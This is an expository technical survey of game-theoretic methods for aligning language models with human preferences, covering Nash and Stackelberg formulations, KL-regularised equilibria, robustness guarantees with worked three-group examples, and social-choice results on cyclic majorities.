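# Robustness guarantees of leader-follower, minimax and self-play methods for aligning language models with human preferences

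## How preference training becomes a game

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers take a model that already writes fluent text, show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and adjust the model to produce more responses like the ones they chose. The usual method scores responses and trains the model to raise the average score. Another family of methods treats training as a game in which the model has to do well against an opponent, which may be a second language model, a shifted dataset or a wrong estimate of what people want. The appeal of these methods is a worst-case guarantee, meaning a minimum level of performance that holds whatever the opponent does.

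How useful such a floor is depends on what the opponent may choose and what it observes before choosing. The two common labels in this literature, "leader-follower" and "minimax", specify neither, and both are often applied to the same problem.

### From comparisons to a reward

Each item of preference data is a triple (x, y_w, y_l) of a prompt, the response an annotator chose, and the response the annotator rejected. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The annotator chose a response that apologises and offers a new deadline over one that tells the student to say they were busy. The label records which response the annotator preferred, but not by how much.

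The Bradley-Terry model turns such labels into scores. It assumes that each response has a scalar reward r(x, y), and that the difference of two rewards fixes the probability of each outcome:

p(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here p is the preference function, the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers y to y' for prompt x. As Zeng and colleagues explain, the formula follows if an annotator perceives each reward plus an independent random error (from a Gumbel distribution) and picks the larger total. The response with the higher reward is then preferred 73% of the time if the reward gap is 1, and 88% of the time if the gap is 2. This is a strong assumption. If annotators choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the formula requires them to choose A over C exactly 88% of the time. If they choose A over C only 60% of the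 time, no reward function reproduces their choices, even though they still consistently rank A above B and B above C.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the Bradley-Terry model in two steps. Developers first fit the reward by minimising −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))] over the data. They then train the policy π, the rule that gives each response its probability (here, the language model itself), on the objective

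max_π E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E averages over prompts and over responses from π. The second term is KL regularisation. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), is zero when the policy matches a fixed starting model, the reference policy π_ref, and grows as the two come apart. The weight τ sets the price of moving away.

This objective has an exact solution: π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x). The normalising constant Z(x) sums over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a language model. Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) gets around the obstacle by solving the equation for the reward, r(x, y) = τ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + τ log Z(x). In a difference of two rewards for the same prompt, Z(x) cancels. Substituting that difference into the reward-fitting loss gives a loss on the policy alone:

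L_DPO(π) = −E[ log σ( τ log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − τ log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ].

DPO computes the reward from the policy's own probabilities, so it needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning, but it still makes the Bradley-Terry assumption.

### Preferences without a reward

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption. It trains a model that takes both responses as input and outputs p(y ≻ y' | x) directly. The only condition is antisymmetry, p(y ≻ y' | x) = 1 − p(y' ≻ y | x). Such a model can represent a preference cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) points out that no reward can represent this cycle, because it would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Pooling annotators' votes can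 produce a cycle even when each annotator is consistent.

Munos and colleagues claim as a second advantage that the exact preference function for a pair of responses does not depend on the policy that generated the data. A fitted reward changes with that policy because it scores each response relative to the others in the data. They concede that this independence assumes a perfect model and unlimited data, and that a preference model fitted to finite data may still depend on which responses people compared.

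A general preference function does not determine what to optimise. When preferences form a cycle, every response loses to some other, so no response is best. One solution is to train the policy against a fixed opponent. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) as maximising the policy's win rate against a predetermined distribution of responses, minus a KL penalty. IPO uses general preferences but involves no game, because the opponent never adapts. A high win rate against that opponent therefore does not guarantee success against a stronger one.

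### The two games

The game appears once the opponent optimises too. Write p(π ≻ π') for the average of p(y ≻ y' | x) when y comes from π and y' from a rival policy π'. Munos and colleagues solve

max_π min_π' p(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

The rival's penalty has a plus sign because the rival is minimising. One player's gain is the other's loss, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The game is symmetric, so both players use the same policy, called the Nash policy. Without the penalties, this policy wins at least half the time on average against any rival. The penalties make the equilibrium unique, and Munos and colleagues also favour them because the estimated preferences are likely to be more accurate for the kind of response the reference policy produces.

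Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, changed what the rival knows. Their first player, the Leader, draws a response y. The second, the Follower, reads that response and answers it with y' from a policy ω(· | x, y):

max_π min_ω E[ p(y ≻ y' | x) + τ_F KL(ω ‖ ω_ref) − τ_L KL(π ‖ π_ref) ].

The Follower has its own reference policy ω_ref, and each player has its own penalty weight. The Follower learns to improve on a given answer, so it can also be used for that after training.

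Self-play is a way of computing the solution of the simultaneous game, although it is often listed beside these objectives as if it were another one. The direct approach trains two policies against each other, which doubles the memory and tends to be unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that one policy is enough. If two players start from the same policy and use the same update rule, antisymmetry gives them the same loss, so they make the same update and remain identical at every step. The second copy is therefore redundant, and a single model trained against its own outputs approaches the Nash policy, which they call the minimax winner.

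The proof for self-play relies on the symmetry between the players. Pásztor and colleagues also run both players on one network, with a different prompt for each role, but the proof does not carry over because the Follower receives information that the Leader does not. The term "self-play" is also used in SPIN (Self-Play Fine-Tuning), which Zeng and colleagues describe as training a model to distinguish expert demonstrations from its own earlier outputs. SPIN aims to imitate the demonstrations and uses no human comparisons.

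### What the adversary controls

Other methods keep the max-min form but change what the adversary chooses. In *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the adversary alters the data. For each recorded comparison, the policy implies a reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses, given by the same formula as in DPO. The adversary can shift the distribution of these gaps by up to a distance ε, and the policy is trained to maximise the average of log σ(gap) after the shift.

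In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), the adversary picks both a rival policy and the preference function. The preference function must come from an ambiguity set, which contains the candidates over which the guarantee has to hold. Here, those are all the preference functions within a divergence ρ of the estimated one.

In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) also use a Follower that reads the Leader's response, but they change the payoff to how much an ensemble of preference models disagrees about a pair of responses. The Follower tries to increase the disagreement and the Leader tries to avoid it. Pairs on which the models disagree become candidates for human labelling. In APO, which Cai and colleagues describe, the policy's opponent is the reward model. It is trained in a loop with the policy because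 fixed preference data stop matching the policy's outputs as they change.

| The adversary controls | It observes | It cannot change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival policy | At most the trained policy's probabilities | The preference function | Munos and colleagues; Swamy and colleagues |
| A rival that answers each response | The realised response | The preference function, or the ensemble of preference models | Pásztor and colleagues; Formenti and colleagues |
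| The distribution of preference data | The trained policy and the reward gaps it implies | The Bradley-Terry form; the limit ε | Chu and colleagues |
| The preference function, together with a rival policy | The trained policy's probabilities | The estimate at the centre of the set; the limit ρ | Ahmed and colleagues |
| The reward model | The policy's current outputs | The original human comparisons | APO, in the survey by Cai and colleagues |

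A policy that no rival beats under an estimated preference function is not protected against errors in that function, because no player in the game can exploit them. Robustness to the data adversary does not cover preference cycles, because that adversary acts on reward gaps and so cannot produce a cycle.

### Why "Stackelberg" and "minimax" can name one problem

In a Stackelberg game a Leader commits first and a Follower responds after observing the commitment. The general definition, which Cai and colleagues give, allows each player a payoff of its own. The Follower picks the response b(π) that maximises J_F(π, ·), and the Leader, anticipating this, solves max_π J_L(π, b(π)). Now let the payoffs be zero-sum, J_F = −J_L. Maximising J_F is the same as minimising J_L, and the Leader's problem becomes

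max_π min_ω J_L(π, ω).

That is a max-min problem, and it is how Chu and colleagues write down what they call a Stackelberg equilibrium. (A paper whose Leader minimises a cost, like that of Formenti and colleagues, has min-max in the same place.)

Going first does not disadvantage the Leader. The minimax theorem guarantees this when each player chooses from a fixed, compact and convex set and the payoff is concave in the maximiser's choice and convex in the minimiser's. The preference game meets these conditions. A Follower who learns only the Leader's policy therefore does no better than an opponent who moves at the same time, and the Stackelberg and Nash solutions coincide.

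The game of Pásztor and colleagues also meets the conditions. Its solution differs from the Nash policy mainly because of what the Follower sees, not the order of commitment. Without the penalties, a rival who knows only the probabilities of a fixed policy π can limit its expected win rate to min_y' E_y[p(y ≻ y')]. A rival who reads each response first, like a rock-paper-scissors player who sees the opponent's hand before choosing, can limit it to E_y[min_y' p(y ≻ y')], which is never larger and usually smaller.

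The order of play matters in two of the other designs. Ahmed and colleagues note that the minimax theorem fails for their adversary, whose two choices are multiplied together in the payoff. In the game of Chu and colleagues, the set of shifts the adversary may choose from depends on the Leader's policy, so it is not fixed until the Leader commits. The terms "leader" and "follower" do not reliably indicate whether order matters. Ahmed and colleagues use them for their two policies, although the follower never sees a sampled response.

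### How the preferences can be wrong

Misspecification is a mismatch between the preferences that training assumes or estimates and the preferences people have. It has at least four sources, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

The functional form can be wrong, as when a developer fits a Bradley-Terry reward to cyclic preferences. More data does not fix this. The fitted reward is a compromise, and Pásztor and colleagues show that the top-ranked response can depend on which pair is left out of the data. A general preference function removes this problem but not others. Pásztor and colleagues list the need for a well-specified and representative preference function as a limitation of both their own method and the Nash approach.

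Even when the model has the right form, estimation error remains because the data are finite. Formenti and colleagues describe why this error does more harm than its average size suggests. Human comparisons cover a small part of the space of prompts and responses, and outside it the data don't constrain the estimate. Optimisation then favours the responses that the estimate overvalues, so errors grow instead of cancelling. More general models also have more to estimate. For 100 responses to one prompt, a Bradley-Terry reward has 99 free parameters and a general preference function has 4,950, one for each pair. Neural networks share information between pairs, so the real difference is smaller than these counts imply, but the general function is still harder to estimate.

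Labels may also be noisy or corrupt. If annotators press the wrong button with probability ε on every comparison, a true preference probability p is recorded as 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2). As long as ε is below one half, this pulls every probability toward one half but leaves every majority in place. The unregularised Nash policy therefore does not change, while under KL regularisation the noise has the same effect as raising the penalty from τ to τ/(1 − 2ε). Systematic error is more dangerous. Chu and colleagues worry about models that label their own training data, where a bias in one round feeds the next. What counts as noise is also not always clear. Formenti and colleagues observe that p(y ≻ y' | x) can describe the share of annotators who prefer y or one decision-maker's degree of belief that y is better, so a 60–40 split could be a fact about the population or a measure of uncertainty.

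Preferences can also change after deployment. Ahmed and colleagues mention shifts in who provides the feedback. Pásztor and colleagues point out that developers nearly always train a model on the pooled preferences of many annotators, while a single person then uses it. Clean and plentiful training data does not protect against these changes, but an ambiguity set helps if the later preferences fall inside it.

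### What a guarantee can be about

Papers in this field often present theorems about different objects side by side. Some theorems take a preference function as given and state a property of the exact equilibrium, such as the Nash policy's win rate of one half. These hold even if the preference function misrepresents human preferences or training never finds the equilibrium.

Other guarantees concern the estimated preference function. Some bound its distance from the true one, and others give a lower bound that holds for a whole set of preference functions. Ahmed and colleagues prove a bound of the second kind, which applies if the true preference function is in their set. The user sets the radius of that set, either by deriving it from the amount of data or by simply picking a value.

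A third group of guarantees covers the training algorithm. These usually bound the duality gap, which is the total that the two players could gain by each changing strategy alone, and is zero at equilibrium. Some proofs cover only the average of all the models seen in training, while others establish a stronger property, last-iterate convergence, which covers the final model. Munos and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for an algorithm that stores a separate probability for every response. Their language-model experiments use a gradient method inspired by that algorithm, which the proof does not cover.

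Suppose training in the simultaneous game without a KL penalty ends with a duality gap of g on the estimated preferences, and the estimate is within δ of the truth for every pair of responses. Under the true preferences, the policy then wins at least 1/2 − g/2 − δ of the time against any rival. More training reduces g but does not change δ. Accuracy on every pair is hard to guarantee, because the rival may produce responses that no annotator compared.

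## What each equilibrium guarantees when preferences are known

Suppose a developer knows the exact preference function and training finds the exact equilibrium. Neither happens in practice, but under these conditions any weakness in a guarantee comes from the game itself and can be found with simple arithmetic. We start with zero KL penalties and one fixed prompt, so p(y ≻ y') needs no x.

### The Nash floor of one half

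Let v be the highest win rate that a policy can secure against every rival, v = max_π min_π' p(π ≻ π'). It cannot exceed one half, because a rival can copy π, and two copies of one policy each win half the time. The harder part is to show that v reaches one half. Antisymmetry carries over from responses to policies, p(π ≻ π') = 1 − p(π' ≻ π). Substituting this into the same problem with the order of play reversed gives

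min_π' max_π p(π ≻ π') = 1 − max_π' min_π p(π' ≻ π) = 1 − v.

The left-hand side is the win rate a policy can reach when it moves second and knows its rival. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, moving second brings no advantage in this game, so v = 1 − v and v = 1/2. The Nash policy therefore has a win rate of at least 1/2 against any rival. Munos and colleagues rely on the same theorem for their equilibrium. Swamy and colleagues use a later generalisation by Sion and score preferences from −1 to 1, so a win rate of 1/2 appears as zero in their paper.

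The Nash policy also wins at least half the time against any rival on each prompt separately. If it won less than half the time against a rival on some prompt, that rival could copy it on every other prompt and win more than half the time overall.

The Nash policy's win-rate guarantee need not hold for each annotator, because the win rate averages over annotators as well as over the responses that the two policies draw. Swamy and colleagues argue that randomising avoids solutions that leave a significant part of the population consistently unhappy, which is true of the cyclic example they discuss but not in general. If 60% of annotators prefer A to everything else, the Nash policy always answers A, however much the other 40% dislike it.

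Swamy and colleagues state their result for a convex and compact class of policies, and the floor covers only rivals from that class. Neural networks of a fixed size do not form a convex class, since averaging the output probabilities of two networks usually gives a policy that no single network of that size can reproduce. A rival from outside the class, such as a larger model that writes answers the trained model cannot, may win far more than half the time.

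When one response beats every other by a majority, the Nash policy always plays it, because any other response would lose to it more often than not. Under an exact Bradley-Terry model, that response also has the highest reward, so the preference game and reward maximisation agree. Munos and colleagues warn that the two can still disagree, even with a perfect Bradley-Terry model. This can happen when the choice of policies is restricted. Suppose the developer can deploy one of two policies. The safe policy always gives an answer with reward 0. The gamble gives an answer with reward 10 40% of the time and an answer with reward −2 otherwise. The gamble has the higher average reward, 2.8, but wins only 47% of comparisons with the safe policy, because a win counts once however large the reward gap is. Reward maximisation therefore selects the gamble, while the preference game selects the safe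 policy.

### What changes when the Follower reads the response

Suppose the trained policy is a Leader that commits first. If the Follower learns only the probabilities π, the Stackelberg and Nash solutions coincide. The Leader can therefore commit to a mixed policy, one that randomises between responses, without losing its guarantee of a win rate of at least one half.

In Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback (SLHF), Pásztor and colleagues let the Follower read the realised response, so it can give each y the reply that makes y look worst. Write m(y) = min_y' p(y ≻ y') for the result. The Leader's win rate is Σ_y π(y) m(y), a weighted average of these worst cases, and the Leader maximises a weighted average by putting all the weight on the largest term:

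y_L = argmax_y min_y' p(y ≻ y').

The value m(y) is at most one half, because the Follower can always repeat y. It equals one half only if no other response beats y by a majority. The Leader's floor is therefore below one half exactly when every response loses to some other response, as happens in a preference cycle.

Pásztor and colleagues conclude that the Leader gains nothing from randomising and that a deterministic equilibrium always exists, though it may not be unique. The Leader compares responses only by their worst pairwise result, and can choose one that loses to every other response by a majority.

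### A worked example with three groups of annotators

Pásztor and colleagues compare the two solutions on a population of three groups of annotators, each with a consistent ranking: 40% rank A over B over C, 30% rank B over C over A, and 30% rank C over A over B. The majority preferences form a cycle, with p(A ≻ B) = 0.7, p(B ≻ C) = 0.7 and p(C ≻ A) = 0.6.

With shares α₁, α₂ and α₃, all below one half, Pásztor and colleagues give the Nash policy as 1 − 2α₃ for A, 1 − 2α₁ for B and 1 − 2α₂ for C. Here that is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). Its win rate against each fixed response is:

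- against A: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.5
- against B: 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.5
- against C: 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5

Any rival policy mixes these three responses, so no rival does better than one half.

The Leader plays A because A has the highest worst-case win rate. A wins 40% of the time against its worst opponent, C. The worst case for B is 30%, against A, and the worst case for C is 30%, against B.

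If a rival can read each response before answering, the Nash policy gets the worst case for each response it draws, which averages 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.34. The Leader's policy always produces A, so it gets 0.4 whether or not the rival reads the response first.

| Guaranteed win rate | Rival knows the policy but not the draw | Rival reads the realised response |
|---|---|---|
| Nash policy (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.50 | 0.34 |
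| SLHF Leader (always A) | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Which policy is more robust depends on what the rival observes. The left-hand column applies when annotators compare two models' answers side by side, because neither model has seen the other's answer. The right-hand column applies when a user takes one model's answer to a second model and asks for a better one.

The pattern holds for any shares below one half. Against a rival that reads the response, the Leader secures the largest share and the Nash policy secures α₁² + α₂² + α₃². This sum is never larger than the largest share, and equals it when the three groups are the same size. Against a rival that cannot read the response, the Leader secures the largest share and the Nash policy secures one half. In the example, the Leader's policy does six percentage points better than the Nash policy against the first rival and ten points worse against the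 second.

These floors apply to the Leader's response. A system that shows users the Follower's response instead has a different floor. In the example, the Follower always sees A and replies C. C beats A but loses to B 70% of the time, so a rival that knows the system can answer B and hold its win rate to 0.3. Training the Follower to improve on a given answer does not guarantee a floor against other answers.

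Pásztor and colleagues regard the randomness of the Nash policy as a drawback in applications that need consistent output. Munos and colleagues regard it as a strength, because a mixture reflects the diversity of preferences. In the example, the Leader always gives the 30% of annotators who rank A last their least preferred response. The Nash policy gives annotators their least preferred response 34% of the time on average, but no group receives it more than 40% of the time. Win rates do not determine which policy is better, because that depends on whether occasional bad answers for everyone are preferable to constant bad answers for one group.

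Munos and colleagues also claim that the Nash policy is less sensitive to the make-up of the population. With three groups of nearly equal size, they show that a small change in the shares shifts the Nash probabilities slightly but switches the reward-maximising policy from one response to another. The claim holds near equal shares but not everywhere. In the cycle above, if the first group's share is 0.49 and the other two groups split the rest evenly, the Nash policy is (0.49, 0.02, 0.49). At a share of 0.51, A beats both alternatives by a majority and the Nash policy becomes (1, 0, 0), so a two-point change in one share removes a response that the policy had used almost half the time. The SLHF Leader plays A at both shares, but its choice jumps where two groups tie for the largest share. The Nash policy's guaranteed win rate stays at one half throughout, even where the policy itself changes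 abruptly.

### The equilibria with KL penalties

Training in practice keeps the KL penalties, and a single fact yields both regularised equilibria. For any score h(y), reference distribution r and weight τ > 0,

max_q { E_q[h] − τ KL(q ‖ r) } = τ log Σ_y r(y) exp(h(y)/τ).

The objective is maximized only at q*(y) ∝ r(y) exp(h(y)/τ), and its value at any other q is lower by exactly τ KL(q ‖ q*). Formenti and colleagues prove this by expanding KL(q ‖ q*).

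In the Nash game, each player faces the equilibrium policy as its opponent, so the score of a response is its win rate against that policy, p(y ≻ π*). The result is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ π*)/τ) / Z.

Only one policy satisfies this equation, but the unknown policy appears on both sides, so finding it takes an iterative algorithm. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) writes the same condition in terms of logits, the unnormalised log-probabilities of a language model. At equilibrium, the logits equal the reference logits plus the win rates against π* divided by the penalty weight.

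SLHF has an explicit solution because the Follower's problem does not depend on the Leader's policy. Given y, the Follower's score for a reply is p(y' ≻ y). Its policy is therefore

ω*(y' | y) = ω_ref(y' | y) exp(p(y' ≻ y)/τ_F) / Z_F(y),

and the best penalised payoff it can achieve is τ_F log Z_F(y). The Leader's payoff from playing y, before its own penalty, is one minus that amount:

V(y) = 1 − τ_F log Z_F(y).

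Applying the same fact to the Leader, with V as the score, gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(V(y)/τ_L) ∝ π_ref(y) Z_F(y)^(−τ_F/τ_L).

Formenti and colleagues prove this form for any payoff that depends on the prompt and the two responses, and show that SLHF is the special case in which the Follower's payoff is p(y' ≻ y).

The proof in the SLHF paper arrives at a different Leader. Pásztor and colleagues solve the Follower's problem correctly, but then define the Leader's reward as E[p(y ≻ y')] with y' drawn from ω*. Their own objective also contains the Follower's penalty, which depends on the Leader's response because the Follower moves further from its reference for some responses than for others. The correct reward is

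V(y) = E_{y'∼ω*}[p(y ≻ y')] + τ_F KL(ω*(· | y) ‖ ω_ref(· | y)).

The version published at ICLR 2026 still omits the second term. The equilibrium exists and is unique despite this error, because the same argument works with the correct reward. However, the Leader policy given in the paper does not solve the problem it states.

In the three-group example, with uniform reference policies and both weights set to 0.1, the correct Leader plays A, B and C with probabilities 0.53, 0.24 and 0.23. Leaving out the missing term changes these to 0.59, 0.20 and 0.21, which reverses the order of B and C. The discrepancy can be much larger if, for example, one reply always beats y, but the reference Follower produces it only 1% of the time and otherwise gives replies that always lose to y. With τ_F = 0.1, the correct value of y is then 0.46, while the value without the term is 0.004. A response that wins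 30% of the time against everything would rank below y under the correct formula and far above it under the other.

This happens because the penalty is larger for replies that the Follower's reference rarely produces. For any reply y', V(y) is at most p(y ≻ y') + τ_F log(1/ω_ref(y' | y)), where the second term is the Follower's penalty for answering with y'. A Leader trained on the SLHF objective is therefore protected mainly against replies that its Follower can reach with a small penalty. Leaving out the term means that rare replies carry no penalty once the Follower has moved towards them.

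The gradient that Pásztor and colleagues give for language models has the same omission, since the Leader's update contains its own penalty but not the Follower's. Formenti and colleagues include both. At the weight of 0.001 that Pásztor and colleagues selected in their main comparison, the Follower's penalty equals 0.1 for every hundred nats (the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms) between the Follower and its reference, so whether it noticeably changes a trained model depends on how far the Follower has moved.

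As the penalty weight τ_F falls to zero, V(y) approaches the worst case m(y) and the two formulas agree. As τ_F grows, the Follower stays closer to its reference policy, and V(y) approaches the average win rate of y against that policy. If the reference policy also does not depend on the Leader's response, the Leader's problem becomes the one that Identity Preference Optimisation solves.

### What the penalties do to the floor

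*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) states that the equilibrium payoff J(π*, π') is always at least 0.5. That is correct, but J includes the KL penalties, so the statement is not about how often people prefer the model's answers. Rearranging it for the win rate gives

p(π* ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 + τ [KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − KL(π' ‖ π_ref)].

The regularised Nash policy still wins at least half of its comparisons with any rival that is at least as close to the reference policy. A rival further from the reference may win more than half, and its possible margin grows with τ and with the extra distance. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes the same two KL terms in its measure of suboptimality, as does *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) in its measure of regret. A policy that scores perfectly on either measure can therefore still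 lose most comparisons with a rival far from the reference policy.

The shortfall τ KL(q ‖ q*) from the previous section turns the inequality into an exact equation:

p(π* ≻ π') = 1/2 + τ [KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π' ‖ π*) − KL(π' ‖ π_ref)].

Setting π' = π_ref shows that the regularised policy beats the reference policy with probability above one half whenever the two differ. The excess over one half is τ times the sum of the divergences in both directions. The unregularised Nash policy is guaranteed only a win probability of at least one half against any policy, including the reference. Regularisation strengthens the guarantee against policies near the reference but weakens it against policies far from it.

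How much the guarantee weakens depends on τ and on how far the two policies are from the reference, which vary widely between training runs. If τ = 0.001, the trained policy is 20 nats from the reference and a rival is 300 nats away, the bound on the win rate is 0.5 − 0.28 = 0.22. That distance is plausible for a rival that always gives the same 300-token answer. With τ = 0.1, a rival only five nats further away than the trained policy brings the bound down to zero. The bound is pessimistic, since the exact equation adds the positive term τ KL(π' ‖ π*), but the theorem alone guarantees no more. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) proves a similar general result for game-playing algorithms, showing that an equilibrium of the penalised game is an approximate equilibrium of the original one, with an error proportional to the penalty weight.

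In the three-group example, regularising towards a uniform reference with τ = 0.1 changes the Nash policy from (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) to about (0.427, 0.267, 0.306). A rival that always plays A now beats it, and its floor against rivals that cannot see the sampled response is 0.477. The regularised Leader has nearly the same floor, 0.475, because the penalty makes it randomise. Against an unpenalised rival that sees each response, the Nash policy secures 0.343 and the Leader 0.353. Without regularisation, the two policies' guarantees differed by ten points when the rival could not see the response and by six when it could. At this penalty, they differ by about one point or less.

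The penalty weakens the Leader's guarantee in the same way as the Nash policy's. Against any Follower ω, the Leader's win rate is at least the average of V(y) minus τ_F times that Follower's average divergence from ω_ref. The Leader's value is also no longer capped at one half, because a Follower that copies the Leader's response now incurs a penalty of τ_F log(1/ω_ref(y | y)). A value of V above one half therefore does not mean that the Leader's response beats every alternative.

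### Sampling a second answer

Pásztor and colleagues offer another reason to prefer SLHF when a user's taste differs from the pooled preferences and the user can ask for another answer. In the symmetric cycle, where each group makes up one third of the population, the Nash policy is uniform. For a user who ranks A over B over C, two independent draws therefore include A with probability 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or 56%. If the SLHF Leader also draws uniformly and the Follower replies to that draw, the user gets A at once with probability 1/3. The Follower replies to B with A and to C with B, so the chance of seeing A within two answers is 2/3, or 67%. After three answers the Follower has gone round the whole cycle, so the chance is 100%, compared with 70% under the Nash policy.

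The arithmetic is right, but the gain arises because the Follower never repeats an answer. The Nash policy in this comparison draws each answer independently, so it may give the same one twice. If it drew without repeats, the chance of seeing A would be 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 after two answers and 100% after three, the same as in SLHF. In this example, an instruction to give a different answer would work as well as a trained Follower.

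When the groups are unequal, the Follower adds a small benefit beyond avoiding repeats. With shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the Leader plays A and the Follower replies C, so 70% of users see their favourite within two answers. Two independent draws from the Nash policy do this for 56% of users, and two draws without repeats do it for 68%. Avoiding repeats therefore accounts for about 12 points of the 14-point gain over independent draws.

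The calculation also assumes that the user recognises the best answer and keeps it. The second answer is A only when the first was B, which happens one time in three, no better than a single draw from the Nash policy. A product that showed only the second answer would therefore lose the whole benefit. The Follower improves an answer according to the majority, and in this cycle any given user disagrees with the majority's choice one time in three. For this user, that happens when the first answer was A and the Follower replaces it with C, the answer the user likes least.

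The figure for this user also depends on the Leader drawing uniformly. When the groups are equal in size, the Leader is indifferent among the three responses, and Pásztor and colleagues note that any distribution over them is an equilibrium. If the Leader always played C, this user would never see A within two answers. Averaged over the three kinds of user, however, the chance of being satisfied within two answers is 2/3 whatever the Leader plays, because two different answers always satisfy two of the three groups.

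The example also depends on the Follower playing exact best responses and on the cycle including every user's favourite. If the groups instead had shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, A would beat both alternatives by a majority. The Leader would play A, and the Follower's best reply would also be A. The 40% of users who prefer B or C would never see their favourite, however many answers they requested, and the Nash policy would serve them no better.

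## What social-choice theorems say about divided annotators

Fitting a single reward to many annotators' choices treats their disagreements as one person's occasional mistakes, even when the annotators have different preferences. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting rules, offers ways to judge how a training method handles these disagreements, treating responses to a prompt as candidates and annotators as voters. Most of the theorems assume that preference probabilities are known exactly, that there are no exact ties, and that there is no KL penalty.

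### What a reward can represent

A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response by a majority. There is at most one, and there may be none if majority preferences form a cycle. The Smith set, which always exists, is the smallest non-empty set of responses whose members all beat every response outside it by a majority. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Smith set contains only that response. In a three-way cycle with no other responses, it contains all three.

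In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) studied when a reward can represent a population's preferences. They require only that the reward rank y above y' whenever a majority prefers y, which is a much weaker requirement than the Bradley-Terry model's. They prove that such a reward exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle.

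A fitted Bradley-Terry reward can fail to rank the majority's preferred answer first even when the preferences contain no cycle. In an example from the same paper, two of five annotators rank A over B over C, and the other three rank C over A over B. C is the Condorcet winner, since three of the five prefer it to each alternative. The fitted reward nevertheless puts A first, because A wins 70% of its comparisons overall and C only 60%. Fully optimised RLHF therefore always answers A, while the Nash policy always answers C.

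RLHF's choice of A is not obviously worse than C, because picking the Condorcet winner and maximising average satisfaction are different aims. Nobody ranks A last, while two of the five annotators rank C last. If every annotator values a first choice at 1, a second at 1/2 and a third at 0, A averages 0.7 and C averages 0.6.

Liu and colleagues also argue that cycles are nearly unavoidable. If at least three annotators each draw a strict ranking of n responses at random, the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for positive constants c₁ and c₂. This holds if all rankings are equally likely, and also under the Luce model, in which an annotator fills the ranking from the top and picks each next response i with probability proportional to a fixed weight λ_i. As n grows, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero, at a rate of about n^(−1/2) for three annotators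 and close to 1/n for a large panel.

These results are weaker evidence about real populations than they seem. Under the Luce model, a random annotator prefers response i to response j with probability λ_i/(λ_i + λ_j). This is a Bradley-Terry model with rewards log λ_i, so the population from which the panel is drawn has no cycles. Cycles appear in the panel because a fixed number of people rank an ever larger number of responses, so some majorities conflict by chance. A preference model trained on many annotators estimates the population's probabilities, not one panel's. The theorem also assumes that all weights λ_i stay within a fixed range, which is unrealistic when there are a few good answers and countless useless ones.

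In a more relevant calculation, Liu and colleagues take the six possible rankings of three responses and choose at random the share of the population that holds each one. This produces a cycle about 6% of the time. Cycles also occur in real data, but none of this shows how common they are among the responses a language model would plausibly give.

### Which games stay inside the Smith set

Liu and colleagues prove that when no Condorcet winner exists, every Nash policy mixes responses only from the Smith set. A response in the Smith set may still receive no probability. In their example of a four-response cycle, the unique Nash policy gives three responses equal probability and the fourth none, although the fourth beats one of the three by two to one.

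Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, asked how far this depends on using the raw preference probability as the payoff. They replaced p(y ≻ y') with Ψ(p(y ≻ y')) for an arbitrary function Ψ. The game always selects the Condorcet winner, where there is one, if and only if

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t ≥ 1/2, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2.

Smith consistency is the stronger property that every solution stays inside the Smith set. For a Ψ that is continuous at 1/2, it holds if and only if Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t < 1/2 and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t. The raw probability and the log-odds payoff log(t/(1 − t)) both satisfy these conditions. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds payoff equals the difference in rewards, so it extends the RLHF objective to preferences that no reward function fits.

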